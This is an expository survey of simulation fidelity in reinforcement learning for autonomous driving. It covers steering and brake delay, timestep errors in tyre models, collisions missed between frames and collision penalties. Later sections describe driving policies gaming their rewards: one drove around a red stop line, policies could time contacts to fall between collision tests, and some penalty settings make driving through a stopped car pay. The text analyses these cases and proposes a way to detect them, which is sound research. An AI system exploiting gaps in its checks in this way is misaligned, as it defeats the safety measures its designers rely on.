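Wang and colleagues measured the steering of a Lincoln MKZ on straight roads, slopes and U-turns. They recorded the commanded and actual steering wheel angles, then delayed the recorded command in steps of 0.02 s to find the closest match. A delay of 0.2 s matched best and reduced the root-mean-square difference between the two angles by a little over 70%.

A measurement of this kind combines delay and lag, because a first-order lag shifts a slowly changing signal by about τ, much as a delay would. The Mercedes figures also combine the two, since they are average times between peaks in the command and peaks in the response. *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* (2017) instead gives a time constant for the steering of a full-size car. This value is a compromise, because the time constant varied with speed and steering torque.

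| Part | Vehicle | Time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Lincoln MKZ (Wang and colleagues) | 0.20 s | delay and lag together |
| Steering | Mercedes-AMG GT 63 S (Werner and colleagues) | 0.14 s | delay and lag together |
| Steering | Full-size testbed (*Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed*) | 0.2 s | time constant |
| Throttle | Mercedes-AMG GT 63 S, engine torque (Werner and colleagues) | 0.28 s | delay and lag together |
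| Throttle and motor braking | Test car with an electric motor (de Haan and colleagues) | 0.15 s + 0.067 s | delay + time constant |

None of these figures covers friction brakes, where a late response probably matters most. De Haan and colleagues braked their car only with its motor, and they warn that its disc brakes might have a different delay and time constant.

At 15 m/s, a car covers 3 m during a delay of 0.2 s. *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) models emergency braking with the same lag equation and notes that the lag adds significantly to the stopping distance. Solving the equation for a car that brakes from speed *v* to a standstill gives the extra distance:

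$$\Delta s \approx v\,(d+\tau) - \tfrac12 a\tau^2,$$

where *a* is the full deceleration. Take *v* = 15 m/s, *a* = 8 m/s² and an assumed brake lag of 0.3 s with no dead time. Instant brakes would stop the car in 14.1 m, and the lag adds 4.1 m. A policy that has learned to brake at the last possible moment for a stationary vehicle would therefore hit it at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h.

### Why a policy trained without delay oscillates

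Suppose a car is *x* metres to one side of its lane centre and moves back at a speed proportional to that error. With a delay, the correction depends on where the car was *d* seconds earlier:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -k\,x(t-d).$$

The gain *k* sets how strongly the car reacts. When *d* = 0, the error shrinks as $e^{-kt}$, so every positive gain is stable and a higher gain always reduces the error faster.

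With the delay, a solution of the form $e^{\lambda t}$ requires $\lambda = -k e^{-\lambda d}$. At the edge of stability the car swings from side to side with constant amplitude, so λ = *i*ω. Matching the real and imaginary parts gives ω*d* = π/2 and ω = *k*. The loop is therefore stable only if *kd* is below π/2, or about 1.57. At that limit the correction arrives a quarter of a cycle late, so it keeps pushing the car after the car has crossed the centre.

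A return without oscillation needs a real, negative λ. Substituting λ = −*s* gives $k = s e^{-sd}$, which has a maximum of 1/(*ed*) at *s* = 1/*d*. So *kd* can be at most 1/*e*, or about 0.37.

For a delay of 0.2 s, these limits are *k* = 7.9 per second for stability and *k* = 1.8 per second for a return without oscillation. The table is for a car that has stayed 10 cm off centre until the correction begins.

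| Gain *k* | *kd* | What happens to the 10 cm error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per second | 0.2 | shrinks steadily, and half is gone after about 0.6 s |
| 5 per second | 1.0 | becomes 5 cm on the other side, then each swing is about half the previous one |
| 10 per second | 2.0 | becomes 15 cm on the other side, then each swing is nearly 40% wider than the previous one |

Training without delay favours gains that can make a car with delay unstable. If the simulator updates the error every 0.1 s, each step multiplies it by 1 − 0.1*k*, so a gain of 10 per second removes the whole error in one step. Where the reward depends mainly on staying near the lane centre, reinforcement learning will push the policy towards that gain. With a delay of 0.2 s, the same policy makes the car weave more and more widely until it reaches a steering or tyre limit or leaves its lane.

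A real policy is more complicated than one gain and can also use the car's heading to ease off before it reaches the centre, which helps. But steering changes the car's heading before its position, so the sideways error responds later than the equation assumes. These effects will change the exact limits, but strong corrections still tolerate less delay than gentle ones.

In experiments with hand-designed controllers, the effect of ignoring delay depended on the task. De Haan and colleagues found that an ordinary controller that ignored the delay could still keep a car at a distance from the one in front, using gentle gains of 0.2 and about 0.7. Werner and colleagues had the much harder task of holding a car in a continuous drift. Their simulated car began to oscillate as they added delay, and above 95 milliseconds the oscillations became catastrophic. Their real car, a Mercedes, spun out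 when its controller didn't compensate for the actuators. A drifting car is unstable even with perfect actuators, so 95 milliseconds is not a limit for ordinary driving.

A moderate overshoot can cause a crash when there is an obstacle nearby. In *Delay-aware Robust Control for Safe Autonomous Driving* (2021), a simulated Toyota Prius without delay compensation ran wide in its first turn and hit a stationary obstacle while returning to its path.

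### Commands that are still on their way

Delay also hides information from the policy. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the current observation and the next command are enough to predict what happens next, apart from chance. With a delay of 0.2 s and a timestep of 0.1 s, the policy has already sent two commands that the car hasn't carried out. Two cars may have the same position, speed and heading while one is about to steer left and the other right. The Tartu menu has 91 commands, so the same observation could occur with any of 8,281 pairs of pending commands.

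Adding the past commands to the observation solves this problem. In their stability analysis, De Haan and colleagues include every command sent during the delay in the state of the car. Their controller runs every 10 milliseconds, so a delay of 150 milliseconds means 15 stored commands. For lag, the policy only needs to observe the current steering angle and acceleration, because these summarise the effect of all earlier commands. The Tartu policies don't observe the steering angle.

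A controller can also use the stored commands to predict where the car will be when the next one takes effect. Werner and colleagues run a vehicle model 170 milliseconds ahead from the measured state, using the commands already sent. Their controller then bases its steering on the predicted state. With this predictor and some extra braking to control speed, the real Mercedes drifted through a figure of eight and stayed within 1.1 m of its path. A learned policy that observes past commands can learn to make a similar prediction.

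It will only learn this if the training simulator includes the delay. Otherwise the past commands are useless inputs, because the car has already carried them out. Simulating a delay just requires a queue: each new command joins the back, and the vehicle model takes the oldest one from the front. A first-order lag needs one more line,

$$u \leftarrow u + \left(1-e^{-\Delta t/\tau}\right)(u_{\text{cmd}}-u),$$

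which closes 39% of the gap per step when Δ*t* = 0.1 s and τ = 0.2 s. Unlike tyre forces, neither addition requires a shorter timestep, and the computing cost is negligible.

Designers can also vary the delay and lag between training episodes so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact value. Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (*Race to Recovery*, 2026) trained a policy to regain control of a skidding one-tenth-scale car, using lag constants fitted to the vehicle. Because the car had no sensor for its steering angle, they varied the steering lag with a standard deviation of 5%, up to a maximum of 15%. This range would be far too narrow for a car whose actuators nobody has measured, since the measurements above suggest a combined delay and lag of perhaps 0.1 to 0.3 s.

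With a wide range of delays, however, the policy can only infer the current delay by comparing several past commands with the car's response, so it needs a memory or a long enough history. Without either, it has to drive cautiously enough for the slowest actuators in the range.

### Training with and without realistic actuators

The clearest comparison uses a robot of about 100 kg whose front and rear wheels steer in opposite directions. In *DRL-Based Pose Control for Double-Ackermann Robots Under Actuation Uncertainties*, Zaim, Daniel and colleagues (2026) had the robot reach a given position and heading in an empty area a few metres across. They trained policies in PyBullet, a physics simulator that carried out wheel commands almost instantly, and tested them in Gazebo, where the manufacturer's control software added acceleration limits, delays and other gradual responses.

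One policy trained with actuators that responded instantly. Another trained with limits on steering acceleration, so the wheels took time to reach a commanded angle. A third had the same limits but sent 20 commands per second instead of 40. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended within 10° of the target heading and within the stated distance of the target position.

| Training | Distance allowed | Success in PyBullet | Success in Gazebo |
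|---|---|---|---|
| Instant actuators | 15 cm | 100% | 45% |
| Instant actuators | 10 cm | 98% | 25% |
| Steering acceleration limits | 15 cm | 96% | 92% |
| Steering acceleration limits | 10 cm | 78% | 69% |
| Limits, half the command rate | 15 cm | 94% | 74% |
| Limits, half the command rate | 10 cm | 69% | 47% |

The policy that scored best in the training simulator scored worst in Gazebo. At 10 cm, it lost 73 percentage points when moved to Gazebo, while the policy trained with limits lost 9. Because both policies faced the same change of simulator, the difference shows that most of the first policy's failures came from its reliance on instant steering.

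Zaim and colleagues chose the limits after observing how the robot behaved in Gazebo, so they had fitted the training to the test. They list only one random seed, so another training run might give somewhat different numbers, although a gap this large is unlikely to be luck. The limits make the steering respond gradually but add no dead time, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of delay by itself. Zaim and colleagues also report that the policy trained with limits transferred to the real robot without further tuning, but give no success rate for it.

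Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues (2025), in *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning*, did make such a comparison on a real one-eighth-scale race car. They trained two policies entirely in simulation, one with first-order lag in the steering and wheel speed and one without it. Both policies then drove 20 laps of a 17 m track.

| Driver | Fastest lap | Average lap | Off-track error |
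|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained with lag | 5.561 s | 5.768 s | 0.00216 m·s |
| Policy trained without lag | 6.430 s | 6.785 s | 0.00118 m·s |
| Expert human | 5.847 s | 5.939 s | 0.01970 m·s |

The off-track error is how far the car strayed outside the track multiplied by how long it stayed there, averaged per lap. Training without the lag made the average lap 18% slower, and the resulting policy lost to an expert driver whom the policy trained with lag beat. The policy trained with lag steered earlier, which compensated for the slow response, while the other steered late.

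However, the slower policy's off-track error was about half that of the faster one, possibly because it lost speed while correcting its late turns and so had more room for error. In this test, the missing lag reduced performance without making the car less safe, but the car was alone on the track and didn't have to brake for other traffic.

In another test on the same car, a policy that commanded wheel speed directly did as well in simulation as one that commanded changes in wheel speed. On the real track, the direct policy often went more than 20 cm over the boundary and couldn't complete ten laps without a crash. Both policies had trained with the lag model, so modelling the lag doesn't remove the need to limit abrupt commands.

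The evidence for full-size cars is less direct. *Reinforcement Learning from Simulation to Real World Autonomous Driving using Digital Twin* (Voogd, Allamaa and colleagues, 2022) describes steering policies trained for a small electric car, the Simrod, and tested in a car park. A policy trained on a kinematic bicycle model strayed 49 cm from its path on average, and one trained on a detailed vehicle model strayed 35 cm. In simulation the policy trained on the kinematic model had strayed less, 17.5 cm against 26.3 cm. The paper lists actuation delay as one cause of the gap between simulation and reality, but the detailed model also included suspension and tyre behaviour, so the 14 cm difference can't be attributed to delay alone.

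In *Beyond Planning*, Wang, Li and colleagues trained their network through a vehicle model with rate limits and lags in the steering, throttle and brakes, which earlier similar models had left out. On Bench2Drive, a driving benchmark that runs in CARLA, the network switched the brakes on and off 64% less than a widely used system and reduced average jerk by nearly half. But it also replaced that system's hand-tuned controller with a learned one, which could account for much of the improvement.

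## Coarse timesteps and collisions missed between frames

A simulator computes cars' positions only at discrete moments, usually a tenth of a second apart. Long timesteps make a car's path deviate from the curve that the vehicle model describes. They can also make a tyre model unstable, and they let two cars pass through each other between steps without the simulator detecting a collision.

### Physics, commands and collision tests

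Three intervals matter here, and they can differ. The physics step is the amount of time the vehicle model advances a car in one calculation. The command interval is how long the car holds each command from the policy, and the collision interval is the time between tests for contact. The table shows usual settings, including those of highway-env, a small simulator of motorway traffic.

| Simulator | Physics step | Command interval | Collision test |
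|---|---|---|---|
| Waymax | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | every 0.1 s |
| GPUDrive | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | every 0.1 s |
| PufferDrive | 0.1 s | 0.1 s | every 0.1 s |
| Gigaflow (training) | 0.3 s | 0.3 s | covers the whole 0.3 s |
| highway-env | 0.067 s | 1 s | every 0.067 s |
| MetaDrive | 0.02 s | 0.1 s | every 0.02 s |
| CARLA at 20 frames a second | 0.01 s or less | 0.05 s | every physics step |

Waymax, GPUDrive and PufferDrive take their step from Waymo's recordings, which have ten frames per second. (Fu and colleagues print the rate as 0.1 Hz, evidently a slip, since a nine-second recording would then hold a single frame.)

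Gigaflow's published totals imply a training timestep of 0.30 seconds. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues equate 4.4 billion transitions with 42 years of driving, and a trillion with 9,500 years, which both give that figure. They raised the control frequency for the long test in which the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents, so that result wasn't obtained at the training timestep.

A long command interval also slows reactions. At 20 m/s, a car with a 0.3 s interval travels 6 m before the policy can respond to anything new. *TerraTransfer* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) copied Gigaflow's vehicle model but shortened the step to 0.1 s, partly to make the policy react faster.

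### How a coarse step widens a turn

The simplest way to compute a car's next position is the forward Euler method, which moves the car in a straight line along the heading it had at the start of the step:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + v\cos\psi_t\,\Delta t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + v\sin\psi_t\,\Delta t.$$

In a turn with yaw rate ω, the heading changes by ωΔ*t* during the step and averages ψ + ωΔ*t*/2. The simulated car's direction of travel is therefore ωΔ*t*/2 too far towards the outside of the bend. After a distance *s*, the car is about *s*ωΔ*t*/2 away from where it should be.

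A car travelling at 15 m/s and turning at 0.5 rad/s follows a bend of 30 m radius. With a step of 0.1 s, its simulated direction is off by 1.4°, and after one second it is about 0.4 m out of place. With a step of 0.3 s, the errors grow to 4.3° and 1.1 m.

Every step is off by the same angle, so the car still drives a circle of almost exactly the right radius. The circle lies too far forward by *v*Δ*t*/2, half the distance covered in one step, as if the car had started the turn half a timestep late. The error therefore doesn't keep growing all the way round the bend. The car leaves a right-angle bend 0.75 m wide of the true path with the short step and 2.25 m wide with the long one.

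For a policy in training, this is a minor problem. The policy observes the simulated position, so it learns to turn slightly early, and a real car's steering delay calls for an early turn anyway. The error matters more when a simulator's output has to match a recording or a real path. (It is also why a coarser step happened to improve the kinematic predictions in the test by Kong and colleagues.)

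The correction takes very little computation. If the simulator uses ψ + ωΔ*t*/2 in place of ψ, the direction is exact in a steady turn, and only a small error in distance remains. In the example, that error is below 2 cm after one second, even with a step of 0.3 s.

### Why tyre models become unstable at low speed

Tyre forces cause a much worse problem. The slip angle depends on the ratio of sideways to forward speed. A sideways drift of 10 cm/s gives a slip angle of 0.3° at 20 m/s, but 5.7° at 1 m/s. The tyres therefore resist the same drift about twenty times as hard at the lower speed, and in a real car they stop it almost at once.

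A coarse simulation calculates the force opposing the car's drift at the start of a step and applies it for the whole step, long after the drift should have stopped. The force then pushes the car the other way, so the next step begins with a larger drift in the opposite direction.

The yaw rate shows this most clearly. With linear tyres, and leaving out its coupling to the sideways motion, an unwanted yaw rate *r* dies away at the rate

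$$\lambda = \frac{l_f^2 C_f + l_r^2 C_r}{I_z v},$$

where $C_f$ and $C_r$ are the cornering stiffnesses of the two axles. Forward Euler multiplies *r* by 1 − λΔ*t* at each step, so *r* shrinks only if λΔ*t* is below 2.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Numerically Stable Dynamic Bicycle Model for Discrete-time Control*, give the values for a hatchback of 1,412 kg. For this car, λ is about 286/*v*, or 36 per second at 8 m/s, so a forward Euler step of 0.1 s multiplies any yaw error by about −2.6. With the sideways motion included, the factor is about −2.5, and the error would grow about 10,000-fold in a second. In their simulation at 8 m/s, forward Euler did become unstable at this step length.

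By the same equations, a 0.1 s step is stable for this car only above roughly 13 m/s (48 km/h), which excludes most city driving. At 1 m/s, the step would have to be shorter than 7 milliseconds to be stable.

Ge and colleagues solve the problem by computing the tyre force from the motion at the end of the step, an idea they take from the backward Euler method. For the yaw rate alone, this gives

$$r_{k+1} = r_k - \lambda\Delta t\,r_{k+1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_{k+1} = \frac{r_k}{1+\lambda\Delta t}.$$

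The multiplier now lies between 0 and 1 however large λ becomes. Multiplying the top and bottom by *v* also removes the division by zero at a standstill. The new multiplier does lose some accuracy. At 8 m/s, about 22% of a yaw error remains after one 0.1 s step, compared with about 3% in the exact solution.

The backward Euler method normally finds the next state by repeated approximation, which is slow. Ge and colleagues avoid this by solving for the sideways speed and the yaw rate separately, each with a single formula. They prove that errors stay bounded if the matrix that carries small errors from one step to the next has a norm of at most 1, and they check this condition for the hatchback from 0 to 15 m/s.

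They then compared their model and a kinematic bicycle model with a detailed car in CarSim. Each model predicted four seconds of driving after a sudden steering input, in 0.1 s steps. The table gives the root-mean-square position error.

| Initial speed | Stable dynamic model | Kinematic model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.31 m | 0.28 m |
| 4 m/s | 0.60 m | 0.73 m |
| 8 m/s | 1.83 m | 3.62 m |
| 10 m/s | 3.89 m | 6.85 m |

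The kinematic model was slightly better up to 3 m/s, and the dynamic model roughly halved the error from 6 m/s upwards. This is a hard test because the models must predict four seconds ahead without correction. At 8 m/s, the steering angle of 15° would also require about 6 m/s² of lateral acceleration in the kinematic model.

The method has a drawback for reinforcement learning because its formulas depend on linear tyres, whose force has no limit. A designer could add a friction cap. Alternatively, the designer could use a tyre law that saturates and run the vehicle model in shorter steps, without changing the policy's command interval. At 3 m/s, forward Euler needs steps of about 0.02 s for this car, so the simulator would run the vehicle model five times per command and the neural network once.

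### Contacts that begin and end between two tests

Suppose two cars, each 4.5 m long, meet head-on at 20 m/s each in a simulator that doesn't compute collision forces. Their bounding boxes overlap from when the front bumpers meet until the rear bumpers pass, which takes 0.225 s (9 m of relative movement at 40 m/s). Testing for overlap every 0.1 s will detect it at least twice. Testing every 0.3 s can miss it, because the cars can be 1.5 m short of touching at one test and 1.5 m past each other at the next.

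If a contact lasts for a time *T* and begins at a random moment, the chance that every test misses it is

$$P_{\text{miss}} = \max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{T}{\Delta t}\right).$$

For the head-on meeting at 0.3 s, this is 25%. Head-on contacts are easy to detect at 0.1 s, since the two cars would need a combined speed of 90 m/s (324 km/h) to pass through each other between tests. At 0.3 s, a combined speed above 30 m/s (54 km/h each) is enough.

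Collisions in which only the corners of two cars overlap can be arbitrarily short. They can happen at a junction when one car has almost cleared the other's path as the other arrives. A simulator that checks for collisions every 0.1 s has a 60% chance of missing a contact that lasts 0.04 s.

The frequency of such contacts can be estimated for two cars, each 1.8 m wide and travelling at 15 m/s, that cross at right angles. Each car occupies the other's path for 6.3 m of its travel, or 0.42 s. If their arrival times are random, all contact durations from zero to 0.42 s are equally likely, and the average chance of missing a contact is Δ*t* divided by 0.84 s, provided Δ*t* is at most 0.42 s.

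| Contact | Duration | Missed at 0.1 s | Missed at 0.3 s | Missed at 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-on, 20 m/s each | 0.225 s | 0% | 25% | 55% |
| Corner clip | 0.04 s | 60% | 87% | 92% |
| Right-angle crossing, 15 m/s each, all contacts | up to 0.42 s | 12% | 36% | 58% |

The missed crossings would cause more than scratches in reality. With a timestep of 0.1 s, the average missed contact lasts a third of a step, during which a car moves half a metre. The front of one real car would hit the last half metre of the other at 54 km/h.

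Some benchmarks do check for collisions as rarely as in the last column. Xiong and colleagues evaluated their policy on HUGSim, a benchmark that rebuilds camera views from recorded drives. The simulation ran in steps of 0.1 s, but the collision score used the boxes only at keyframes 0.5 s apart.

Another term in the score partly makes up for this. At each keyframe, it projects all vehicles up to one second ahead at their current velocities, in steps of 0.2 s, and lowers the score if any boxes would overlap. It could therefore flag the head-on meeting even when no keyframe falls within it. But its penalty is smaller than the one for a contact at a keyframe, which reduces that keyframe's score to zero. A contact projected 0.2 s ahead leaves 43% of the score if the driving is otherwise comfortable.

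Counting missed contacts would probably raise most collision rates published at a 0.1 s timestep only modestly. Rothenhäusler and colleagues' unconstrained PufferDrive policies had a measured collision rate of about 0.48%. If every collision were a right-angle crossing at 15 m/s with random timing, the true rate would be about 0.55%. Rear-end collisions happen at low relative speeds and last much longer, so the real correction should be smaller. Limits on acceleration and jerk changed the rate far more than this correction would.

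### Road edges, stop lines and waypoints

The same arithmetic applies to thin objects. A stop line has almost no thickness, so a 4.5 m car touches it for 4.5 m of travel. If the simulator tests for contact every 0.1 s, the car would have to exceed 45 m/s to cross the line undetected. With a test every 0.3 s, it could do so above 15 m/s, and at 20 m/s the simulator would miss a quarter of crossings. If the simulator tested only the car's centre point, it would miss nearly every crossing, unless it compared which side of the line the point was on before and after each step.

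Simulators test for road edges differently. Waymax counts a car as off the road whenever it is on the wrong side of the edge, so a car that crosses the kerb and stays there will fail the next test. GPUDrive registers a collision when the car overlaps the edge. A car 1.8 m wide would have to move sideways at 18 m/s to jump an edge between tests, but it can cut across the tip of a kerb or traffic island in less than a timestep.

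GPUDrive also simplifies the shape of road edges. Kazemkhani and colleagues start with points 0.1 m apart and remove the least important ones, which leaves 10 to 15 times fewer. If the remaining points are 1.5 m apart on a bend of 15 m radius, the straight segments between them deviate from the curve by about 2 cm, far less than the 1.5 m that a car at 15 m/s travels between collision tests.

Gigaflow checks for collisions between steps as well as at them, but it checks whether the car has left the road only at each step. This off-road test checks the centre and corners of the car. It also checks whether the car's box contains any marker points placed just outside the road, which catches small islands. At 20 m/s with a step of 0.3 s, the boxes at successive steps are 1.5 m apart along the path, so the test can miss a small island in the gap.

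Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also had to prevent false detections, because spurious gaps in the map's road surface, some under a millimetre wide, made cars appear to be off the road. During training they therefore counted any test point within 15 cm of the surface as on the road.

Checking only at intervals can also miss a success. In the Tartu simulator, a car counts as reaching a waypoint when it comes within 1 to 3 m of it, depending on the vehicle. At 15 m/s, a car with a 1 m limit that passes 0.9 m from the waypoint is within range for 0.06 s, so it has about a 40% chance of passing without receiving the reward.

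### Could a policy learn to use the gaps?

The arithmetic shows that a policy could benefit from missed contacts, but it is not evidence that any driving policy has learned to time its contacts to fall between tests. The stop-line trick that Sisask and colleagues documented is similar, but it exploits a gap in space rather than time. The policy drove around the red line, which required only a free oncoming lane, whereas jumping over it between tests would have required a speed of 45 m/s.

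The possibility is worth taking seriously because the tests happen at the same moments as the policy's decisions, so their timing is not random relative to its actions. Accelerating or braking at 4 m/s² for one second moves a car 2 m from where it would otherwise have been. At 15 m/s, this is more than the distance the car travels between two tests, so a policy has enough control to determine where in a crossing the tests will fall.

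Training also penalises only the contacts that the simulator detects. As the policy learns to avoid those, undetected contacts could make up a growing share of the contacts that remain, well above the 12% expected if their timing were random.

However, such timing has to be precise, and the other car is changing its speed too. The Tartu simulator also varies each vehicle's response to acceleration commands by up to 10% without showing the policy the value, which shifts a car by up to 20 cm in that one-second example. If the policy can't control the timing, clipping a corner isn't worth the risk, because a contact lasting 0.04 s still has a 40% chance of being detected with a 0.1 s timestep. For a Tartu driver with the full collision penalty at 15 m/s, that is an expected loss of 1.0, equal to the reward for four waypoints. Leaving some space is easier to learn and avoids both detected and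 undetected contacts.

I suspect deliberate timing is rare at a timestep of 0.1 s, but an ordinary review of failures wouldn't reveal it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues watched many videos of collisions to separate programming and numerical errors from bad driving, because very rare bugs came to dominate the incidents of a good policy. This works for false alarms, but a missed contact creates no incident, so nobody would think to watch the video.

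Researchers could easily check whether a trained policy uses the gaps between frames by saving the positions from its test drives, interpolating between them, and repeating the collision test every 0.01 s. Finding far more extra contacts than expected if their timing were random would suggest that the policy was using the gaps.

### Remedies and their cost

The most obvious remedy is to test for collisions more often. Testing every 0.02 s would always detect the 0.04 s clip and reduce the misses in right-angle crossings from 12% to 2.4%, but it would still miss some contacts shorter than 0.02 s.

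The extra computing time depends on what the simulator repeats within each step. Metrics take up 112 of the 131 milliseconds in a Waymax step, so moving the vehicles and running every metric five times per step would make the step more than four times slower. Repeating only the vehicle collision test, without the slow search for road edges, should take much less time. Kazemkhani and colleagues also name collision checking as a possible bottleneck in GPUDrive, which uses a tree of nested boxes to rule out pairs of objects that are far apart before any detailed test.

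Enlarging the boxes requires no extra tests, but it creates false collisions. For the right-angle crossing at 15 m/s, each car would need an extra 0.375 m on every side for all contacts to last at least 0.1 s. The simulator would then report a collision whenever two cars passed within 0.75 m of each other, which is normal in a narrow street. For contacts to last at least 0.3 s, the margin would be 1.1 m, and the simulator would treat each car as 4 m wide, which is wider than a lane. A small margin may still help to encourage caution.

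A swept test is better because it covers the path between two states. Gigaflow expresses one car's position relative to the other at the start and end of the step. It then draws a straight line between the two positions of each corner and checks whether any of these lines crosses the other car's box. It repeats the check with the two cars swapped. Two rectangles always touch first at a corner of one of them, so checking all eight corners is enough if the corners move in straight lines.

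In a turn, the relative paths are slightly curved. For a car cornering at 4 m/s² towards an oncoming one, both at 15 m/s, the straight-line approximation can be off by over 10 cm with a 0.3 s step, but by less than 2 cm with a 0.1 s step. The check also requires movement, so Gigaflow uses an ordinary overlap test for the starting positions.

Gigaflow limits the work by dividing the map into a grid and comparing only cars that share a cell. It enters each car as a rectangle that covers both its old and new positions. For a 4.5 m car moving at 15 m/s with a 0.3 s timestep, this rectangle is about 9 m long, so more pairs need checking. Gigaflow still reaches its high throughput, so the extra computation is a weak reason for leaving out a swept test.

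Continuous collision detection goes further and calculates when the contact begins. For two rectangles that don't rotate during the step, it is enough to compare them along four directions, the length and width of each car. Along a direction *n*, the two overlap while

$$|d_n + w_n t| \le r_n,$$

where $d_n$ is the initial distance between their centres, $w_n$ is their relative speed and $r_n$ is half their combined extent. The cars touch if there is a moment within the step when this holds in all four directions. In the head-on example, with the noses 1.5 m apart at the start, the contact begins after 0.0375 s and ends after 0.2625 s. Rotating cars require a few repeated approximations, which take longer, but only pairs that are already close need them.

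The exact time also gives the cars' positions at first contact. With tests every 0.1 s, the two oncoming cars may overlap by up to 4 m when the simulator first detects the collision. This hardly affects a fixed collision penalty, but a simulator that computed forces from the depth of the overlap would push the cars apart with far too much force.

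## Overlapping bounding boxes and what a simulated collision costs

A simulator tests for a collision by checking whether two rectangles overlap. Many training simulators compute no contact force, so cars that overlap keep their speed and heading unless the designers specify otherwise. Without such a rule, a collision only incurs a penalty, which for some policies in training is smaller than the reward for driving on.

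### Testing two rotated rectangles

Two rectangles are apart if a straight line fits between them. There are infinitely many lines to try, but if any line fits, then one parallel to a side of one of the rectangles also fits. This is the separating axis theorem, and it is why the four directions used in continuous collision detection, the length and width of each car, are enough. At any one moment, the cars overlap only if

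$$|d\cdot n| \le \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{2}\big(\ell_i\,|u_i\cdot n| + w_i\,|s_i\cdot n|\big)$$

holds for all four directions *n*, where *d* joins the centres, $\ell_i$ and $w_i$ are the length and width of car *i*, and $u_i$ and $s_i$ are unit vectors along and across it.

Two cars, A and B, are each 4.5 m long and 1.8 m wide. B's centre is 3 m behind and 2 m to the left of A's, and B is turned 45° to the left relative to A.

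| Direction | Distance between centres | Half the combined extent | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of A | 3.00 m | 4.48 m | yes |
| Width of A | 2.00 m | 3.13 m | yes |
| Length of B | 0.71 m | 4.48 m | yes |
| Width of B | 3.54 m | 3.13 m | no |

The last direction has a gap of 0.41 m, so the cars don't touch. A test that used only A's directions would have reported a collision.

In code, the separating axis test is a short loop. f1tenth_gym_jax's *Collision Models* documents a function that projects both bodies onto one axis and returns true if there is a gap. Boxes in three dimensions need 15 axes, according to RWTH Aachen's *Spatial Lookup*, so testing flat rectangles takes somewhat less computation. The theorem holds only for convex shapes, and Kazemkhani and colleagues list this restriction among GPUDrive's limitations. An articulated lorry in mid-turn isn't convex and would need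 two boxes.

### What happens after an overlap

When a car's bounding box overlaps another car's, the simulator's designer can end the episode for that car, remove it from the scene, stop it where it is, or let it drive on through the other car.

| Simulator | What happens to the car | What the collision costs |
|---|---|---|
| Nocturne | removed | all reward still ahead, including 80 for the goal |
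| GPUDrive | drives on, stops or is removed, as the user chooses | nothing by default, with optional penalties |
| PufferDrive | drives on by default | 0.5 or 1.0, depending on the edition of the guide |
| PufferDrive, Tartu version | episode ends if *C* is at least 0.5, otherwise drives on | *C*(1 + 0.1*v*) |
| Waymax | drives on | whatever the user puts in the reward |

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* compares GPUDrive's three options for handling a collision. Stopping the car comes closest to a real crash, but the other cars have to learn to drive around the wreck. Removing the car is simple and needs no explicit penalty, since a removed car can't reach its goal. But most cars crash within ten steps at the start of training, so frequent resets slow the simulator down, and the policy may have trouble reaching the later part of a scene.

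Letting cars drive on after a collision gives the policy more varied experience, but requires a penalty to discourage collisions. A car driving at random collides far more often than it reaches its goal, so a policy that gets mostly penalties early in training may learn to stand still unless it is made to explore more. The paper's policies were trained this way, with a penalty of 0.75 for each collision and a reward of 1 for reaching the goal.

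Ending an episode at a collision punishes the car only if the reward it would otherwise have collected is positive, as it is in Nocturne. Fu and colleagues trained their DQN drivers in Waymax with a reward that gave −1 for each timestep in a collision, −1 for each timestep off the road, and nothing positive. If a collision had ended the episode under that reward, a car stuck off the road could have avoided many penalties by hitting something.

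A simulator's settings file doesn't always show which collision option is in force. Emerge Lab's *Simulator Guide*, which gives PufferDrive's collision penalty as 0.5, warns that the simulator reads the `collision_behavior` setting but doesn't use it when it moves the cars. A researcher who chose "stop" in that version would have trained with cars that kept driving after a collision. SUMO, a traffic simulator, registers collisions inside junctions only if the user switches on an option. Without it, driving through another car in a junction would carry no penalty.

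### When driving through another car pays

Many rewards combine a bonus for progress with a penalty for collisions. The highway-env documentation describes this as the usual pattern, with speed as the measure of progress. Any such reward determines how much progress offsets a collision, and in the Tartu reward that amount varies by driver. Each driver's coefficient *C* is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and a driver with *C* below 0.5 continues after a collision.

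Suppose a stopped car blocks the lane and a waypoint just beyond it gives a reward of 0.25. For a driver with *C* = 0.05 travelling at 10 m/s, the penalty for hitting the car is 0.05 × (1 + 1) = 0.10. If the simulator applies this penalty only once, driving through the car to the waypoint gives a net reward of 0.15.

Sisask and colleagues write "at every timestep" beside the comfort penalty and several other terms but not beside the collision penalty, which suggests that it applies only once per collision. But they built their simulator from PufferDrive, and Emerge Lab's *PufferDrive simulator guide* lists the collision penalty among the rewards for each step. If Sisask and colleagues kept that logic, the penalty would repeat for as long as the boxes overlap. Two 4.5 m cars overlap for 9 m of travel, which takes nine timesteps at 10 m/s.

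| | Charged once | Charged every timestep |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for *C* = 0.05 at 10 m/s | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Largest *C* for which one waypoint covers the cost | 0.125 | 0.014 |
| Share of drivers below that value | 12.5% | 1.4% |

If the collision penalty is worded so that it applies only once, about one driver in eight could gain by driving through a stopped car, whereas hardly any could if it applies repeatedly.

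Waiting only delays the waypoint, so the table somewhat overstates the incentive to drive through. Assume a discount factor of 0.99 per timestep and eight waypoints ahead, five seconds apart, with the first almost within reach. Together they are worth about 0.62 now, and each second of waiting reduces that value by roughly a tenth. With a single penalty of 0.10, driving through is better than waiting longer than about 1.7 seconds. A repeated penalty totalling 0.90 exceeds the value of all the waypoints, so waiting is better however long it takes.

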